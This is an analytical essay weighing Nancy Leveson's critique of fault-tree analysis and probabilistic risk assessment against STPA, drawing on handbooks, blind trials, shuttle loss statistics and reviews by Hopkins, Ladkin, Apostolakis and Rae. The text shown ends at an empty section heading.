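Engineers can put a stuck valve, a misled operator and a design error in the same tree. Leveson's remaining objection is that they connect these causes in a straight line. Calling the trees "linear" combines three complaints: that they give each effect a single cause, leave out feedback, and leave out change over time. These complaints need separate answers because the defense is much stronger on single causes than on feedback or time.

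### One cause for each effect

A fault tree branches wherever an event has more than one cause. In the tank example, gas can't escape if both valves stick or if something blocks the pipe, so the tree shows the two stuck valves as a joint cause and the blocked pipe as an alternative. At every step, Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to find the "immediate, necessary, and sufficient" causes of the event above, and there are usually several.

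They also say that "causality never passes through an OR-gate". Their example is a valve that is closed when it should be open. Under the OR gate are three boxes: closed because of a hardware failure, closed because of human error, and closed for testing. Each box is a more specific description of the same event, not a cause of it. Only an AND gate joins causes to an effect, since the events below it bring about the one above by occurring together.

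Analysts can use the remark to catch mistakes. Suppose an analyst draws "fire heats the tank" under an OR gate below "the tank bursts". A fire can burst the tank only if the relief system also fails, so the tree needs an AND gate joining those two events.

The complaint fits event trees better. Each path through an event tree is a sequence, and the analyst chooses where it begins. Analysts attach a fault tree to each safeguard along the path, which restores the branching but doesn't remove that choice. The argument over whether debris in a water intake is a disturbance or a pump failure showed that the choice can matter.

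### Dominoes and barriers

Leveson has made the same complaint about the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defense line up. In her book, she describes it as a reinvention of H. W. Heinrich's older model, in which an accident is a row of falling dominoes.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that Leveson confuses sufficient causes with necessary ones and attacks a straw man. A sufficient cause brings about its effect as long as nothing else changes, as when the fall of the first domino brings down the last. A necessary cause is one without which the effect would not have happened. A failed barrier is a necessary cause of an accident but not a sufficient one, because the next barrier will normally hold.

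Hopkins is defending Reason's model, but the argument also applies to fault trees. Together, the events in a minimal cut set are enough to cause the top event, but if any one is removed, the rest are not. One stuck valve does not disable the tank's relief system or make the other valve stick. Hopkins does grant that barriers often depend on one another and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, in which case the accident does resemble a line of falling dominoes.

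### What counts as a cause?

Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, also builds accident analysis on necessary causes, using a method called Why-Because Analysis. The analyst takes two facts about an accident, A and B, and imagines a world as similar as possible to the real one but without A. If B would not have happened there, A is a necessary causal factor of B, and the analyst draws an arrow between them. In another test, the analyst checks whether B could have failed to happen even with all its listed factors present. If so, the list is incomplete.

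The finished graph branches but contains no loops. Leveson once called the method a "chain of events model". In *Component Reliability and System Safety*, Ladkin (2018) recalls replying that "of" was the only appropriate word in that description.

The test works poorly when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. In the Moerdijk tree, either too little nitrogen or a faltering flow of ethylbenzene would have left dry patches on the catalyst, and both happened. If only one had been absent, the reactor would still have burst, so neither passes the test. A fault tree handles this more easily, with an OR gate.

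In October 2013 Ladkin and Leveson argued about causation on a mailing list for safety engineers. Ladkin (2013), in *The bomb again*, traced two ideas of cause to the philosopher David Hume. In one, causes are events that regularly accompany their effects, which suits road accidents because there are so many. The other, the counterfactual idea behind Why-Because Analysis, suits airliner crashes because each is nearly unique. Ladkin objected that Leveson had announced a new conception of causality with STAMP, and he asked why that conception couldn't have a different name.

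In 2003 researchers in Braunschweig analyzed a train derailment at Brühl, Germany, with both methods. The German railways passed orders down a hierarchy and often had no channel for reports back up. The STAMP analysis counted these missing feedback loops as causal factors. Ladkin thought the railway could fairly answer that it had run this way for over a century, that the arrangement more or less worked, and that a reorganization might introduce weaknesses nobody would know about until trains crashed.

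Leveson (2013), in *Sorry about message just sent*, denied having claimed a new conception of causality. Leveson described STAMP as a new model of how accidents happen, based on systems theory, that included the older models as a subset, and argued that engineers had needed new concepts before, such as thermodynamics when steam engines kept exploding. Leveson suspected that the Braunschweig researchers had misunderstood STAMP, since hierarchies are basic to it. Ladkin asked whether Leveson knew the study and could comment on it. Leveson (2013), in *the bomb again*, declined to continue the discussion, preferring to spend the time applying STAMP to real systems.

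Much of this dispute was about a word, but whether missing feedback helped cause the Brühl derailment is a question of substance. A century of mostly safe running shows that missing feedback is not sufficient for a derailment, though nobody had claimed it was. It could still have been necessary for this one. An analyst could check by asking whether the train would have derailed if reports had flowed upwards. This is Ladkin's own test, which he had suggested that STAMP users adopt.

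### Loops

A standard fault tree has difficulty with feedback. Suppose a spacecraft's cooling system needs electricity and its power system needs cooling. If the analyst draws cooling failure as a cause of power failure, and power failure as a cause of cooling failure, the tree loops forever because power failure is among its own causes.

Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, tell analysts to cut the loop. Under each system, the analyst includes only the failures that begin inside the other one. If P is an internal failure of the power system and T an internal failure of the cooling system, then:

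power lost = P or T

cooling lost = T or P

This correctly shows that either failure disables both systems. It leaves out the kind of feedback that interests Leveson, in which a controller keeps adjusting a process and can get it wrong even when nothing has failed. If the tank's operator reacts to a gauge that lags by a minute, each correction may come too late and make the pressure swing more widely. Neither the gauge nor the valve has an internal failure to put in the tree. The analyst could add an event called "the corrections make the swings worse", but would need a separate model of the control loop to know whether that can happen.

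Ladkin's graphs avoid the problem because they describe accidents that have already happened. For example, the pressure at noon might lead to the operator's action at 12:01, which leads to the pressure at 12:02, so there is no loop. Before an accident, there are far too many possible histories to write out like this.

### When the order of events matters

An AND gate shows that two events must both occur, but not which must come first. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a case in which the order determines the outcome. Adapted to the tank, their case has a pump that cools the contents and a switch that starts a spare if the pump stops.

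- If the switch breaks and then the pump stops, the spare never starts and the tank loses cooling.
- If the pump stops and then the switch breaks, the spare is already running and nothing happens.

Suppose the pump and the switch each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing during a year, and nobody inspects them until the year is over. Both fail in 1 percent of years, but cooling is lost through this route only if they fail in one particular order. Either is equally likely to fail first, so the chance is 0.5 percent. A "priority AND" gate, which requires the events to occur in a stated order, gives this figure, while an ordinary AND gate gives 1 percent.

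If the equipment instead runs until the pump fails, however long that takes, the chance that the switch has already failed depends on the two failure rates, λ:

P(switch fails first) = λ(switch) / (λ(switch) + λ(pump))

If the switch fails on average once in 20 years and the pump once in 5, the chance that the switch fails first is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2), or one in five. The spare would then fail to start in a fifth of pump failures, so the switch is worth testing.

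Vesely and colleagues included the priority gate in 1981 but said that analysts do not usually need it. The example suggests why, since ignoring the order doubled the estimate. That error is on the safe side and small compared with the other uncertainties in most trees.

For systems with many spares and shared parts, engineers developed dynamic fault trees, which use two other gates besides the priority gate. A spare gate lets an analyst model an idle spare that fails less often than a running one, or a single spare shared by two systems. With a functional dependency gate, one event forces a group of others to occur. Two of these gates, one in each direction, can represent the loop between the cooling and power systems without cutting it.

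Accounting for the order of failures makes the model much larger. Minimal cut sets don't record order, so software usually converts the tree into a Markov chain, which lists every state the system can be in and the rate of moving from each state to the next. Ten components, each either working or failed, have 1,024 combinations. If the order of every failure matters, there are almost 10 million possibilities. Katoen and Stoelinga, in *Boosting Fault Tree Analysis by Formal Methods*, write that practical dynamic trees can have hundreds of elements, and their Markov chains millions or even billions of states. According to Junges, Guck and colleagues, in *Fault Trees on a Diet*, this growth prevents the analysis of complex industrial cases.

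Katoen and Stoelinga, who also worked on that paper, think better algorithms can largely solve the problem. One program, Galileo, took more than three and a half hours to analyze a fault-tolerant computer. A newer one, CORAL, merged equivalent states as it went and took about a minute. It also analyzed a larger version of the computer, with over a million states, in 33 minutes.

### Following an accident through time

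Sometimes the outcome depends on when something happens. In the English batch reactor that Leveson describes, the computer held the cooling water at a low flow because an alarm arrived just after the catalyst had gone in. An analyst can include this in an ordinary tree by defining the event as "an alarm arrives before the cooling water reaches full flow". With invented figures of one alarm per 1,000 hours and six minutes for the flow to rise, this happens in about one batch in 10,000. But an alarm in the first minute may be disastrous and one in the fifth harmless, and the tree can't distinguish the two without a model of the reactor's temperature.

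In *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, an opinion paper for NRC staff, Siu stresses that conventional PRAs do account for time. Analysts study how fires grow, how long operators have to act and how soon a plant can regain outside power. They then reduce the results to events that either happen or don't.

In a simulation-driven event tree, a computer model of the plant runs alongside the tree. Wiltbank and Palmer describe RAVEN, a program that works this way, in *Dynamic PRA Prospects for the Nuclear Industry*. The simulation runs until it reaches a condition the analyst has marked as a branching point, such as a temperature at which a part might fail. The program then starts a parallel simulation for each possibility and continues each one until it reaches an end state or becomes too improbable to follow. The same event can occur at different times on different branches. In a trial on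 a simplified reactor that had lost all power, the branches depended on when a diesel generator recovered and how hot the fuel's metal cladding could get before it failed. One run produced 37 branches and 18 complete histories.

Siu hopes that such models will help with errors of commission. At Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, operators turned off or cut back safety equipment, and in each case the plant's condition at the time influenced them. Timing can also make a departure from procedure reasonable. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, operators did not start an emergency cooling method that their procedures called for, partly because they expected to restore the backup water supply in time, which they did. A model that follows both the plant and the operators' reasoning could include that judgment.

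These methods are still rarely used in practice. Siu knew of no current decision about an American plant that relied on the tools under development, although a French team was using a simpler one for an early reactor design. Wiltbank and Palmer also report few practitioners, decades after the first publications. Conventional PRA already has the software, standards and trained staff, and many analysts doubt that the extra work is worth it. Siu adds that more detail does not necessarily make a model more realistic. A simulation of the Moerdijk reactor that treated the catalyst as inert would have had no branch leading to an explosion.

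### Slow drift towards danger

Leveson's hardest cases are systems that become dangerous gradually, as with the decisions that left the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailing with its bow doors open. Hopkins points out that Reason's model includes latent conditions, which may lie dormant for years before an accident. A fault tree can include them too. But this gradual drift changes the probabilities, whereas a latent condition stays the same until something exposes it.

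The defenders' reply is that a PRA describes a system at one time, and that someone must update it when its assumptions lapse. Vesely and colleagues made this a principle in 1981: if a part changes, the system has changed. A four-engine aircraft that loses an engine is a new system, with different landing characteristics, and after a design change the analyst must analyze the new design. Some nuclear plants go further and recalculate their risk as equipment goes in and out of service. (Engineers call this a "living PRA" or a risk monitor. Siu distinguishes it from dynamic PRA, in which time passes inside the model.)

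Updating works well for changes that somebody records. If a technician removes the tank's backup valve for repair, the analyst sets the probability that the valve stays shut to 1. The expected interval between bursts then falls from 50,000 years to about 1,000 until the valve is back. At Bhopal, a monitor of this kind would have shown a steep rise in risk as each safety system went out of operation, if someone had entered the changes. It would have helped only if a manager had acted on the result.

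It works much less well for gradual change. Suppose that careless maintenance doubles the chance that each of the tank's valves sticks, from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. Bursts become two and a half times as frequent. The owner tests both valves every month, or 240 tests in ten years, and would expect two or three failures in that time at the old rate and about five at the new one. But five or more would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed, so a decade of careful records might not show whether the valves had become less reliable.

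The reply also doesn't explain how anyone learns that an assumption no longer holds. At Moerdijk, Shell had a procedure for assessing changes but did not notice that the catalyst's composition had changed. On the *Herald*, an update would have needed someone who could see the separate groups' decisions together. Using STAMP wouldn't provide that person either, but its control structure includes the channels through which such information should be reported, so an analyst has a reason to ask who would report a change and to whom.

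## What happens when the methods are tested?

The accidents discussed so far make poor tests, because anyone who analyzes them now already knows the cause. A fair test needs analysts who don't know what went wrong, or predictions that can later be compared with events. Few tests of either kind exist. Leveson acknowledged in 2026 that very few scientific studies had compared STPA with HAZOP, a method common in the process industries. PRA is much older, but Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, found very little direct evidence on whether it does what its users claim. When they traced a published claim that fault trees often underestimate risk by many orders of magnitude, they found that its source was a hypothetical remark.

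### A blind trial on a nuclear plant design

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry body behind the hybrid method HAZCADS, ran the fairest comparison on record in or before 2013, but it is also one of the least documented. Leveson described it on the safety engineers' mailing list in October 2013. EPRI gave a nuclear plant design to experts in several methods, who worked independently. The methods included fault trees, event trees, HAZOP and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst supposes that each part fails and works out the consequences. EPRI then heard about STPA and added it.

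None of the analysts knew that the plant had already had a serious incident. According to Leveson, STPA performed best and was the only method that found the accident scenario. One of her students had taken part in the STPA analysis and told her that the other methods could not have found the scenario.

*Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides by John Thomas of MIT, supports part of this account. It lists the EPRI project as a blind study of several methods and identifies the system as high-pressure coolant injection, which pumps emergency water into a reactor, but it gives no results. Leveson's report of the outcome is secondhand, since she wrote that everything was proprietary and that she did not know the details. The student had worked on the winning side, and no trial could fully support the student's claim, because a trial shows only what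 some analysts found on one occasion.

EPRI's account is more measured. Three weeks before Leveson's message, an EPRI team that included Thomas discussed its new report on hazard analysis with a committee that advises the NRC. According to the transcript, the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), EPRI's project manager, Ray Torok, said the institute did the work because engineers at its member utilities had complained that the traditional methods were less effective for digital equipment than they would like.

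Torok opened by discussing how methods could be used together. An FMEA analyst spends much of the effort on failures that don't affect safety, and a fault tree could show which parts matter. Torok suggested this might cut a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages, but added "I don't know". Torok also told the committee that software with faults can be perfectly safe if engineers manage the faults at a higher level of the system.

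EPRI concluded from its research that no single method, in its current form, could address all the hazards of digital systems, and it suggested combining two established methods. This is compatible with STPA having won the blind trial, but EPRI would hardly have recommended the combination if either method were enough by itself.

### A fire at a fertilizer plant

The comparison that Leveson considers the most scientific is between STPA and HAZOP (hazard and operability study). In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if a quantity departed from its intended value, as in "no flow" or "more pressure". HAZOP doesn't involve joining events with gates or calculating minimal cut sets, as fault tree analysis does, so its failures are only indirect evidence against fault trees.

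In 2022 Jamal and colleagues compared the two methods on a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant. As Leveson recounts it, a HAZOP team from several disciplines analyzed the system before the plant went into operation. The team's leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, most of them about alarms, interlocks, procedures and conditions such as "no flow".

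The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had not identified that the supply valve for a seal gas had to close whenever another unit, the methanator, shut down, and this contributed to the fire. A team of experienced STPA analysts then studied the same system. They knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant started up, though they could ask questions that arose from their analysis. They identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions the plant later took. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and knew the system less well.

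Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve. According to Jamal and colleagues, the HAZOP team paid too little attention to missing or unsafe logic in the automation, conflicts between controllers, operators' false assumptions about what the automation would do, and common causes that defeat redundancy.

This is good evidence that STPA can lead analysts to a real cause that experts using another method had missed. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better overall, because the researchers compared the methods on an incident that the HAZOP team was already known to have missed. If the HAZOP team had identified the seal gas valve, the plant would presumably have fixed the problem, and there would have been no fire to study. HAZOP could therefore do no better than tie in this comparison. Some of the 436 actions may have prevented accidents that an STPA team would have overlooked,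 but Leveson's account doesn't include a count of those.

Each method also had only one team, so nobody can separate the method's effect from the team's skill. The researchers also had a stake in the result. Leveson's reference list appears to name John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with her, as one of the study's authors.

A single incident says little about how a method will do on the next one. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a method with an unbroken record of success has a more general form, for s successes in n trials when nothing else is known:

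P(success next time) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

After the fertilizer plant, STPA has a 2 in 3 chance under the rule of finding the cause of the next incident, and HAZOP has a 1 in 3 chance. Adding EPRI's trial, which also tested HAZOP, changes these to 3 in 4 and 1 in 4. The gap is worth taking seriously, but using the rule assumes that the incidents are a fair sample of what can go wrong, and accidents that happened despite an earlier analysis are not. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting flaws in a design, as in the automotive software trial that Daniels and Tudor describe.

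Nobody drew a fault tree for the fertilizer plant, so the study can't show how one would have compared with HAZOP. An analyst who took "hydrogen fire" as the top event would have had to ask how hydrogen and air could meet, and might have found the seal gas valve that way. Leveson would expect a fault tree to do worse than HAZOP, because in her view fault trees cover only failures, while HAZOP also covers deviations.

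Leveson complains that other published comparisons usually compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners, often on very simple systems. The objection is fair, so a poor result for STPA in such a study is weak evidence against the method. She asks for more comparisons, including of cost and of how well analysts apply each method once trained.

### A helicopter and a naval vessel

Leveson's group has also compared STPA with official risk assessments of military equipment. In the 2019 article *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson describes two cases and calls the evidence anecdotal.

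The first was an upgrade of the Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware was redundant and the developers had followed a rigorous process for the software. Using STPA, the group found realistic scenarios for this loss and for every other specific failure that the assessment had dismissed as improbable. Leveson's description of these scenarios as "relatively likely" is itself a judgment of probability.

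Unlike the official assessment, the group's analysis also covered conditions like those of a 1994 accident, in which American F-15 pilots shot down Black Hawk helicopters after communications between the crews and air controllers had broken down. But the test was not blind, since the accident was well known by the time of the upgrade.

The second case involved the software-intensive positioning system of a new naval vessel. Those in charge ignored the STPA results and put the vessel into service based on the official assessment. Within two months, it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident "sounds like" one of the scenarios that STPA had identified.

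This case is more persuasive than the helicopter case because the analysis came before the accident. But STPA analysts can produce a long list of scenarios, and a longer list is more likely to include one that resembles a later accident. The article gives neither the wording of the scenario nor the number of others on the list, so readers can't judge the match.

The official assessments also used a risk matrix, a grid on which analysts rate each event by severity and likelihood. One of Leveson's complaints is that these analysts rate failures one at a time and so miss dangerous combinations. This complaint doesn't apply to fault tree analysis, because analysts look for those combinations when they work out minimal cut sets.

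Nuclear engineers have continued to use the methods together. Koivisto's *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment of the Loviisa Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) uses STPA in the PRA of a Finnish plant. Combining the methods may improve a PRA, but it doesn't show which would do better alone.

### Causes that PRA analysts found first

PRA has successes of its own, and Apostolakis gives three examples. The oldest is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its analysts estimated how often a core would suffer severe damage. They also identified an important route, which traditional safety analyses had missed, by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building, the structure meant to hold it in. And they quantified how much common-cause failures and human errors contributed to the risk. Leveson's charges about independence and human error therefore concern two subjects that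 the first full PRA had brought to engineers' attention.

The second example compares PRA directly with FMEA. Engineers had used FMEA to identify 313 scenarios for the auxiliary power units of the space shuttle's orbiter, then screened them and put 106 on a critical items list. PRA analysts later calculated that 20 scenarios accounted for 99 percent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of the 20 were not on the list. The other 88 critical items, together with everything else in the model, therefore accounted for only about 1 percent.

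This helps a manager decide what to fix first. However, the 99 percent is a share of the risk in the analysts' own model, so it excludes the risk from any cause they left out. The two extra scenarios may also have been among the original 313 and dropped in the screening, in which case the PRA analysts corrected a ranking but did not discover anything new.

The third example is a chemical weapons incinerator at Tooele, Utah. While the plant was under construction, PRA analysts found that vapor from the chemical agents could build up and ignite in the airlock that fed a furnace. This scenario dominated the risk to workers. The designers added a vent, and the operators limited how long anything could stay in the airlock. Leveson often objects that analysts assess safety after the important design decisions, when changes are expensive, but at Tooele the analysis came early enough to change the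 hardware.

These examples show that PRA analysts can find causes that others have missed, so the method sometimes passes the second test. They don't show how often it does, because Apostolakis picked them to defend PRA, just as Leveson picked accidents to criticize it, and none was a blind trial. In each case the benefit came from identifying or ranking a scenario, and would have remained even if the probability had been considerably wrong.

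### Comparing predictions with events

Probabilities are harder to check than causes because the events that matter most almost never happen. Rae and colleagues point out that forty years without an accident is negligible support for a prediction of one accident in a million years. A plant that averaged one accident every 1,000 years would still have a 96 percent chance of going forty years without one. For a plant that averaged one every million years, the chance is 99.996 percent, so a clean record barely distinguishes between the two.

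The space shuttle flew and failed often enough to allow a rough check of PRA estimates. Critics of PRA cited old studies that put the probability of failure as low as one loss in 100,000 flights. By 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. Apostolakis replied that an early PRA had put the chance of losing the vehicle between one in 230 and one in 76 flights, with 90 percent confidence, and that this was the right order of magnitude.

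The actual rate, about one in 57, lies outside that range. But two losses are too few to fix a rate precisely. If each flight independently has a probability p of ending in a loss, the chance of at least two losses in 113 flights is:

P(two or more) = 1 − (1 − p)¹¹³ − 113 × p × (1 − p)¹¹²

| Predicted rate of loss | Chance of two or more losses in 113 flights |
|---|---|
| One in 76 flights | 44% |
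| One in 230 flights | 9% |
| One in 100,000 flights | less than one in a million |

The record would thus be unsurprising if the true risk were at the pessimistic end of the PRA's range, and a little surprising if it were at the optimistic end. It practically rules out the figure of one in 100,000. Apostolakis doubts that the studies behind that figure received the rigorous peer review that modern PRAs do, though the early PRA had no formal peer review either.

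The comparison is also only partly a test of prediction, because the 113 flights are the shuttle's whole record up to 2003, including those before the estimate. And a match in frequency doesn't answer Leveson's charge that PRA analysts miss causes. An assessment can get the total roughly right while omitting the causes of the accidents that occur, if its analysts overestimate other causes by enough to make up the difference.

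Apostolakis thinks the more important question is what NASA did with the numbers, and he answers "very little, if anything". NASA had no guidelines on which probabilities were acceptable, and its traditional safety requirements remained in force, so a wrong number did limited harm. But for the same reasons, the shuttle program isn't evidence that PRA improved decisions at NASA.

Analysts can check their estimates for more common events, such as the failure of a single pump, against experience. The NRC does this regularly. But Rae and colleagues note that the results go back into later PRAs as inputs, so they are not independent evidence that the overall estimate is accurate. Good data on pumps also can't reveal an error in how the analyst connected them in the tree.

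### Several teams, one plant

Another way to test a probability without waiting for an accident is to ask several teams to assess the same plant. If their answers differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one team must be badly wrong, even if nobody knows the true risk. Agreement would prove less, since all the teams could make the same mistake, as everyone at Moerdijk did about the catalyst.

Rae and colleagues review three sets of such exercises, whose organizers wanted to learn how risk assessment varied between countries. The teams could choose their own methods, but they started from the same source data and estimated the likelihood of the same event, a gas release that killed members of the public. Their estimates commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and in the worst case by six. For the pressure tank, a difference of six orders would mean that one team expected a burst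 every 50 years and another every 50 million years.

Errors of this size matter when a regulator compares an estimate with a limit. Rae and colleagues cite an NRC study of five reactors, which estimated the risk of an early death for two of them at a tenth of the target. An underestimate of more than a factor of ten could therefore have hidden a risk above the target. They conclude that the results of PRA are not reliable enough to be accurate, and they found no study that contradicted the exercises.

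That conclusion may be too broad for nuclear power. The teams in the exercises chose different methods, whereas nuclear analysts share databases and detailed standards, which should make their answers more consistent. But teams assessing nuclear crews in the HRA simulator trials still often disagreed widely about a single human error. Even nuclear analysts would need a wide margin between their estimate and the limit before relying on the comparison.

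Some uses of PRA can remain valid despite this disagreement. If a team overestimates every scenario by the same factor, its ranking of the scenarios is still correct. Teams that build different models may also notice different dangers, and Rae and colleagues suggest that commissioning several assessments of one system could be a cost-effective way to learn about its safety. But the exercises do undermine the use of a single total to declare a plant safe.

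STPA can't fail this test because its analysts don't estimate probabilities. They could still disagree about scenarios, and one team might miss what another found. Rae and colleagues commend a proposal to count the distinct causal chains that an analysis uncovers. Researchers could apply that measure to both methods if they gave each method to several teams under controlled conditions, to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts.

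The three researchers believe that PRA, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, but they say they can't show it. No one has tested whether it improves safety more than cheaper qualitative methods do. The researchers find the weaker claim that PRA does some good plausible, but they consider it a poor defense of a technique that takes so much time and money.

To address doubts about quality, Apostolakis argues that nobody should use the results of a PRA in a decision until independent experts have reviewed it. Rae and colleagues reply that telling a good assessment from a bad one is a "black art", and that many of the errors are subtle. To help reviewers, they listed possible flaws and sorted them into levels by how badly each one undermines an assessment. At the lowest level, the analysts have recorded so little that a reviewer can't tell whether they did the work properly.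 Rae and colleagues describe the scheme as a hypothesis that will need its own evaluation.

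## Does the critique attack a strawman?

Leveson has herself accused another critic of conventional safety work of attacking a strawman. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls what engineers supposedly do now "Safety-I" and recommends "Safety-II", which pays more attention to what goes right. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replies that hardly anyone practices Safety-I, and complains that Hollnagel almost never cites an engineer who holds the beliefs he attributes to the profession.

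One belief on Leveson's list of strawmen is that engineers describe people's successes and failures in the same way as those of equipment. But her book, published nine years earlier, referred to "engineers' tendency to equate people with machines". The two statements are compatible if the first is about what engineers think and the second is about what they put in their analyses. An engineer may know that people differ from equipment and still enter an operator in a fault tree as if they were a pump.

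### Three targets

The critique could be aimed at the method as handbooks describe it, the method at its best (with good data and the newest tools), or the method as analysts usually practice it. A charge can be true of one version and false of another. The table applies the four tests to Leveson's six charges, and the last column shows which version each charge is true of. A charge that is true of the method at its best is also true of usual practice.

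| Charge | Can trees express it? | Do analysts find it? | Can they quantify it? | Do they do so in practice? | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees contain only failures | Yes | Partly | With physical models and tests | Often not | Usual practice |
| Analysts assume independence | Yes | Only causes they think of | Yes, with good records | Yes in nuclear power | Usual practice in some industries |
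| People appear as unreliable parts | Yes | With newer methods | Roughly | Partly | Usual practice |
| Management drops out | In research models | Weakly | No | Hardly ever | The method at its best |
| Software and design errors drop out | Yes | Weakly | Only for modest targets | Seldom | The method at its best |
| Causes form a straight line | Branches yes, feedback poorly | With simulation | With simulation | Rarely | The handbook method, on feedback |

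### What the critics attribute to PRA

The strawman charge is most convincing when it concerns the assumption that failures are independent. Leveson repeats her claim about Bhopal in *Safety III*, but does not name a PRA that treated such safety devices as independent. The Reactor Safety Study and the 1981 handbook had both drawn attention to dependent failures before the accident, and Apostolakis says analysts give them "particular attention". An analyst who simply multiplied the devices' separate failure probabilities at Bhopal would have ignored published advice.

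Part of the problem is that Leveson treats several models as one. Lecture notes for a system safety course on MIT OpenCourseWare list the neglect of common-cause failures among the limitations of the Swiss cheese model. That criticism is reasonable, because the model has no equivalent of a beta factor. But Leveson classes it as a "linear chain-of-failure-events" model and says that fault tree analysis also produces such chains. She calls a chain linear even when it contains ANDs and ORs, so a defender can't answer her by pointing out that fault trees have gates. She also says that each event in the chain is both necessary and sufficient for the next, which is the confusion Hopkins objected to.

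Leveson calls it unreasonable for Hollnagel to describe whole industries as having one approach to safety, because practice varies between industries and even between companies. The same objection applies to *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), which sums up standard safety engineering in a single column of a table, where the explanation of hazards is "linear chains of failure events". Nuclear analysts who model shared causes and misled operators could fairly say that this column doesn't describe their work.

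The risk scientist Terje Aven's broader reply concerns the idea of risk. In *A risk interpretation of sociotechnical safety perspectives*, Aven and Ylönen (2018) write that most earlier attempts to connect risk analysis with the view that safety depends on people, organizations and technology together relied on traditional concepts and quantitative probabilities. They argue that a newer idea of risk, with uncertainty as a main component, can support that view of safety. In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) adds that the literature on Leveson's and Hollnagel's approaches has dealt with risk only to a limited degree. On this argument, critics who reject risk assessment because it reduces everything to probabilities are attacking a narrow version of it.

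In a University of Stavanger podcast (2025), Aven says that in a broader assessment, analysts would give a likelihood, which may be a range or just a phrase such as "not likely", and say how strong the evidence for it is. In one of his examples, they judge a scenario less than 1 percent likely, call the evidence relatively weak and point to the assumptions that someone could question.

At Moerdijk, an analyst working this way might have written that a reaction between the catalyst and ethylbenzene was very unlikely, but that the evidence was one test from 1977 on an older catalyst. That would have given readers a reason to order a new test, which a bare probability of zero would not. The analyst would still have had to consider the reaction worth mentioning.

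Aven's reply defends risk assessment better than it defends PRA. In the same podcast, he acknowledges that experts often restrict their assessments to probabilities, expected values and historical data, and calls this problematic. If so, the critics are criticizing a real practice, even if risk scientists now recommend something else.

### What the defenders admit

Apostolakis's 2003 list of PRA's limitations is the best evidence against the claim that the critique attacks a strawman, because a defender of PRA wrote it and it describes PRAs as they were at the time. He also discusses each limitation in more detail than a critic would need.

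- **Human errors during an accident.** Analysts had adequate guidance for errors in routine work such as maintenance, but not for an accident in progress. Crews also improvise during accidents and find unusual ways to limit the damage. PRAs leave out these actions too, so they can make a plant look more dangerous than it is as well as safer.
- **Digital software.** Apostolakis praises analysts for not rushing to use models that treat a program as a black box and give it a failure rate on dubious assumptions. This is close to Leveson's contempt for boxes labeled "Software Fails". He would leave protection against software errors to traditional methods, including extensive testing and the use of diverse programs, although Knight and Leveson had shown in 1986 that separately written programs can fail together.
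- **Safety culture.** PRAs "certainly do not" include its influence on how crews behave, and Apostolakis thinks they may never do so. It is easy to blame a bad culture after an accident, but nobody has found reliable indicators of one beforehand.
- **Design and manufacturing errors.** Traditional testing deals with these. Apostolakis takes comfort from an NRC study of the cases in 1998 in which nuclear plants reported that they did not conform to their approved design. Only 1 percent had any safety significance. But plants can report only the errors they have noticed, and nobody had noticed the wiring of the Air Force's indicator light until the system exploded.

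Analysts have since improved their treatment of accident-time errors, but much of the rest of the list still applies.

Rae and colleagues built a scheme for grading risk assessments from flaws they collected in the literature, standards, published peer reviews and their own work in industry. At the second-lowest level, which they call "invalid", the flaws create far more uncertainty than the assessment was meant to resolve. One of these flaws is assuming that a system is safe as long as it behaves as designed, which is almost exactly Leveson's first charge. Others are leaving out the contributions of people, software or organizations when the scope doesn't exclude them. False assumptions of independence appear one level higher, among the flaws of assessments that are valid but inaccurate.

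They also cite a textbook by Aven that describes nineteen misunderstandings about risk, and say these "are not straw men" because they have seen many of them in industrial practice. None of this shows how common each flaw is.

Defenders can also use Rae and colleagues' list of flaws in risk assessments. It includes the omission of software or people, which implies that a good assessment would cover them. But Apostolakis says that PRAs in general left out the effect of culture on crews. Read strictly, the list would make such a PRA invalid unless its scope excluded organizational failures. If the scope did exclude them, Leveson is right that management is missing.

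Individual engineers have reported similar problems. In *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, Miller (2022) describes an explosion at a plant after ten years of working with conventional hazard analysis, and came to see quantitative risk assessment as a root cause of the accident. This is one person's account, but it concerns an ordinary plant rather than a showpiece study. In *PRA*, Mosleh (2014), an insider who helped develop the organizational models that researchers join to fault trees, asks whether users of these assessments get what they think they are getting.

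Leveson is also more careful in some passages. In *Safety III* she draws a chain of events in which moisture corrodes a tank until it bursts. She then says that an analyst could add management decisions to the chain, or a regulator's approval of a flawed design. An analyst could even add a designer's choice of a feature in the operator's interface, "but I have never seen that done". Here she drops the claim that the method can't express these causes. To answer her, defenders would have to produce ordinary assessments that include them rather than quote a handbook.

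### "That was a bad PRA"

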